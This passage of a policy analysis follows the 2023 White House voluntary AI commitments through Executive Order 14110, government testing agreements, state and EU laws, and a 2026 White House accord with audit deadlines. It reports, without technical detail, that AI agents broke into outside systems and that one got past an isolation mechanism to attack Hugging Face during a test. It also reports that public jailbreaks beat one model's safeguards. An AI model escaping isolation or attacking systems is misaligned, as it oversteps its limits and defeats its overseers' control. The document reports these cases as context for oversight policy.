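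It is harder to show that the list led anyone to run a new test. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming in all five areas, and OpenAI had covered all five before it signed. Anthropic's published red-teaming from 2022 had relied on crowdworkers, but within days of signing, the company reported that it had already spent six months testing its models with biosecurity experts.

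## What became of the commitments in government policy, October 2023 to December 2026

The Biden administration had described the commitments as a first step towards binding rules. On 30 October 2023, seven weeks after the September signing, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required some developers to report their models' red-teaming results to the government, but this requirement lasted less than fifteen months. By the end of 2026, the White House was again relying on voluntary commitments, this time from a smaller group of companies.

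### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

The order applied to companies developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security. These companies had to keep the government informed about their training plans, their red-teaming results, who held the model weights, and how the weights were protected.

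Until the government issued guidance on testing, the order required companies to report any tests they had run in four areas: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Commitment 1 lists all four, as well as societal risks such as bias, which the order left out.

The order made only part of the promise mandatory, because it required companies to report tests but not to run them. A company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report and still complied. Companies sent the reports to the Commerce Department, so the public learned nothing from them.

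The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations during training, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A company can count operations, so this was far easier to apply than the July scope clause, which required a debatable judgment about which model was "overall more powerful". The threshold was also high enough that no model known to be on sale that October had crossed it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

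Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had the money to cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations within a few years. Inflection might have crossed it too, since it had announced a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual for training. At 40% of that speed, the cluster would have reached 10²⁶ operations in a little over four months. Among the September signatories, only Nvidia was an obvious candidate. Adobe, Cohere, Salesforce and Stability AI trained much smaller models, and Palantir and Scale AI were not competing to train the largest ones.

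A second duty covered anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at the same precision. It could apply to the big cloud companies even if they trained no frontier model. The order also covered companies that had not signed the commitments, such as xAI, because its requirements depended on computing power.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. Wilfully refusing such a demand is a crime with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Opponents argued that Congress had never meant the Act to be used to supervise AI developers. The administration had few other legal powers to use, since Congress had passed no AI law.

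The Commerce Department began asking companies for information in early 2024. That September it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) counts more than a hundred actions that agencies completed on schedule in the order's first year, though an action could be as small as sending out a survey or publishing a draft.

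### Government testers and the Seoul summit

In November 2023 the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute had no inspection powers, so it too depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

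These agreements filled one of the gaps in commitment 1. OpenAI had picked its own testers for GPT-4, whereas the institute's staff worked for the government and published their own findings. They tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with their British counterparts. The report on Claude, published four weeks after the model's release, found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most of the American tests. Still, the companies could release a model regardless of what the institute found, and fourteen of the sixteen signatories had no such agreement.

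At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all seven July 2023 signatories, Cohere and IBM signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nvidia joined later. Signatories promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

### Revocation, and a missing web page

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes his aim that day as freeing AI from government constraints. The reporting duty ended with the order, and the Commerce Department never finalized its draft rule.

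The commitments survived, in a sense, because they were the companies' own promises and did not depend on the order, so Trump could not revoke them. The new administration neither asked the companies to keep the commitments nor released them from doing so, and no signatory appears to have withdrawn.

One company, Anthropic, briefly seemed to back away from the commitments. On 5 March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed them from the part of its website that tracks its promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed the change. The removal looked selective because Anthropic had left up a different Biden-era promise, about sexual images made without consent.

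Anthropic did not deny the removal, so it seems to have been real. But the company replied that it remained committed to the promises, that its site still described its work on them, and that it would add a section linking that work to the commitments. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments that August, which suggests that the company did add one. Most signatories had no such page. The episode is better evidence that few people were watching than that Anthropic broke a promise.

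At least one signatory cited the commitments in 2026. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, published that June, lists the White House voluntary commitments among the existing US "building blocks" of a safety framework, which suggests that the company did not consider them expired.

### Whether newer laws ended the commitments

The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Three laws are now candidates.

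California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

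New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law after amendments. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have ended any of the commitments before then.

The European Union's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models presumed to pose "systemic risk", including any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

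| Commitment | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Companies publish how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside assessors | Companies must evaluate the riskiest models, including by adversarial testing |
| 2. Information sharing | Incident reports to the state | Incident reports to regulators |
| 3. Model weights | Companies publish how they secure unreleased weights | Companies must secure the riskiest models |
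| 4. Bounties | None | None |
| 5. Watermarking | None (California has a separate law) | Companies must mark AI-generated content |
| 6. Public reports | Due by the time of release | Mostly to regulators and business customers |
| 7. Societal research | None | None |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | None | None |

Someone arguing that the commitments have ended could point out that the 2023 text does not specify whose regulations count, and that these laws cover the promises by which outsiders could best judge the companies. California's law is stricter than commitment 6. A large developer that published its report three weeks after release, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now break that law if the model was above the threshold.

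The companies made their promises to the president, who was asking Congress for legislation, so the natural reading is that only federal rules count, and there are none. Even if state and foreign laws count, neither California nor the EU requires bounties or research on society's greatest challenges, and SB 53 does not apply to a company as small as Stability AI. It seems most sensible to treat the commitments as still in effect, though the promises on reports, and to a lesser extent on testing and weights, now matter much less for the largest developers because the law requires similar things.

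The state laws may not last. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises an administration proposal that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Congress had not enacted it by July. If it did, a company that had treated SB 53 as ending its voluntary commitments would no longer be bound by that law and would not consider itself bound by the commitments.

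### Voluntary testing returns in 2026

The Trump administration kept the federal testing body but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The new name suited the administration's hands-off policy for a while. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public.

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. It was also a return to an earlier policy, as The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) quoted officials as saying that the partnerships built on Biden-era agreements, which the Trump administration had renegotiated. Counting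 the two original agreements, the government now had agreements with four companies that had signed the 2023 commitments in their own name, and with xAI, which had never signed them.

In June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. But that same month the administration forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access by applying export controls to them, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

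The details of the new testing scheme are secret. Officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August and planned to share it only with companies that might take part, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot compare a company's conduct with the framework, although they could do so with the public 2023 text, whatever its weaknesses.

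### The accord of 29 September 2026

During the summer, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. In the worst case, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face during a test. On 29 September, Trump invited the industry's leaders to lunch at the White House and signed a new set of promises with six of them: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which had become part of SpaceX.

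Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the accord is not limited to machines that surpass humans. Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day.

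The text is one page long, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four steps, which the signatories call layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
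2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but committed to following them regardless.

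Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He had promised earlier that day that the government would not support calls for guardrails.

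Nobody has established who wrote the 2023 commitments, but reports name Zuckerberg as the author of Trump's AI industry pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said he began thinking about a pledge the week before, at a state dinner for the Chinese president. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he pitched the idea at the dinner and then drafted the text. If so, one of the companies under scrutiny wrote the standard that all six would have to meet, in about a week. Critics of the 2023 commitments had suspected something similar on much weaker evidence.

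Stan adds that Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign. Both had signed in July 2023.

### What defenders and critics made of it

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Two signatories were more cautious. Zuckerberg told reporters "this is a start", and Amodei, who had been calling for the industry to slow down, used the same words. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interpreted the accord as making self-regulation official, but thought the mention of future laws left room for tougher measures.

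In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the commitment aimed to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, and that innovation includes finding ways to make models safer.

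His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of placing "so much faith in self-policing" just after the hacking disclosures, because the consequences of such incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Audits that find weak controls would still leave companies with a reason to launch before their rivals.

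Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, pointed out that leading developers already had controls of the kind the first step describes. They were also already red-teaming when they made the 2023 commitments, and the effect of this accord will be just as hard to measure for the same reason. But Deutscher also mentions that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had got past an OpenAI mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. That failure is a fair argument for the third step, which asks an outsider to assess whether controls work and not merely whether they exist.

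### A task force and five deadlines

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The ten-person committee appears to have become this force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one of his three deputies is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC is the agency that could treat a broken public promise as deception, but Trump had earlier left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

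On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton would help run a working group on the accord, while another deputy, Emil Michael, built a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

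That system would do much of what commitment 2 left optional. Senator Warner had asked for something similar in July 2023. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they did not discuss new rules at the meeting, so it is unclear how they could enforce this.

The accord itself had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

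| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

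These are firmer than anything in the 2023 text, and by February anyone should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor. Oddly, though, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs standards for the auditor to check, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The board committee could therefore review the company's compliance without an auditor's report. The companies also only "will aim" to hold that meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

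Two people from the auditing business have objected that the accord does not specify who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its controls, agrees to examine only some of them, and then issues a favourable report, which customers might take as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of auditors' work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

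Both work for firms that would gain from such rules, because accreditation keeps competitors out. But the gap is real, and the 2023 text had it too.

### The accord and the 2023 text compared

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Sixteen by July 2024 | Six |
| Stage covered | Mainly new public releases | Training and deployment |
| Testing | Staff and outside experts attack the model, with attention to five risk areas | Controls monitor the model for cyber, biological, chemical and alignment risks |
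| Outside check | Experts look for flaws in the model | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Oversight within the company | Not specified | Internal team and board committee |
| Public reports | One for each significant release in scope | Not among the four steps |
| Bounties, watermarks, societal research | Included | Not among the four steps |
| Deadlines | None | None at first, then five |

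**Testing.** A red-teamer under commitment 1 tries to get the model to help build a weapon, whereas an auditor under the accord checks whether the company has a working process for detecting that risk. A good auditor may well attack the model to find out, and the accord also allows for an "evaluator", but a company could satisfy the third step with a review of its procedures. The accord doesn't mention self-replication or bias by name.

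The accord is clearly stronger than the 2023 text on verification. The 2023 text had no mechanism for checking whether a company kept its word, which the scoring study identified as its main flaw. The accord provides two, an auditor and a board committee. However, both report inside the company, and nothing in the four steps requires anyone to publish an audit, so a company could show a damning report to only three directors and still keep its promise.

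Commitment 1 covered only public releases, but the accord also covers training. This matters because the Hugging Face attack took place during an evaluation. The accord also avoids the old dispute about whether a model has to beat the current frontier, but only by omitting a numerical threshold for "frontier" like those in Biden's order and California's law.

Five of the accord's six signatories had already signed the White House commitments in 2023 (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in July, and Nvidia in September). Only xAI is new, and its addition is significant because it received a failing grade in the July 2026 safety index. The other eleven of the sixteen earlier signatories are absent. This makes sense for Adobe or Salesforce, since the accord concerns companies that train frontier models, but less sense for Microsoft and Amazon. Those two companies' only promises to the White House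 about this general kind of outside testing are still the ones they made to Biden, and no one in government is checking whether they keep them.
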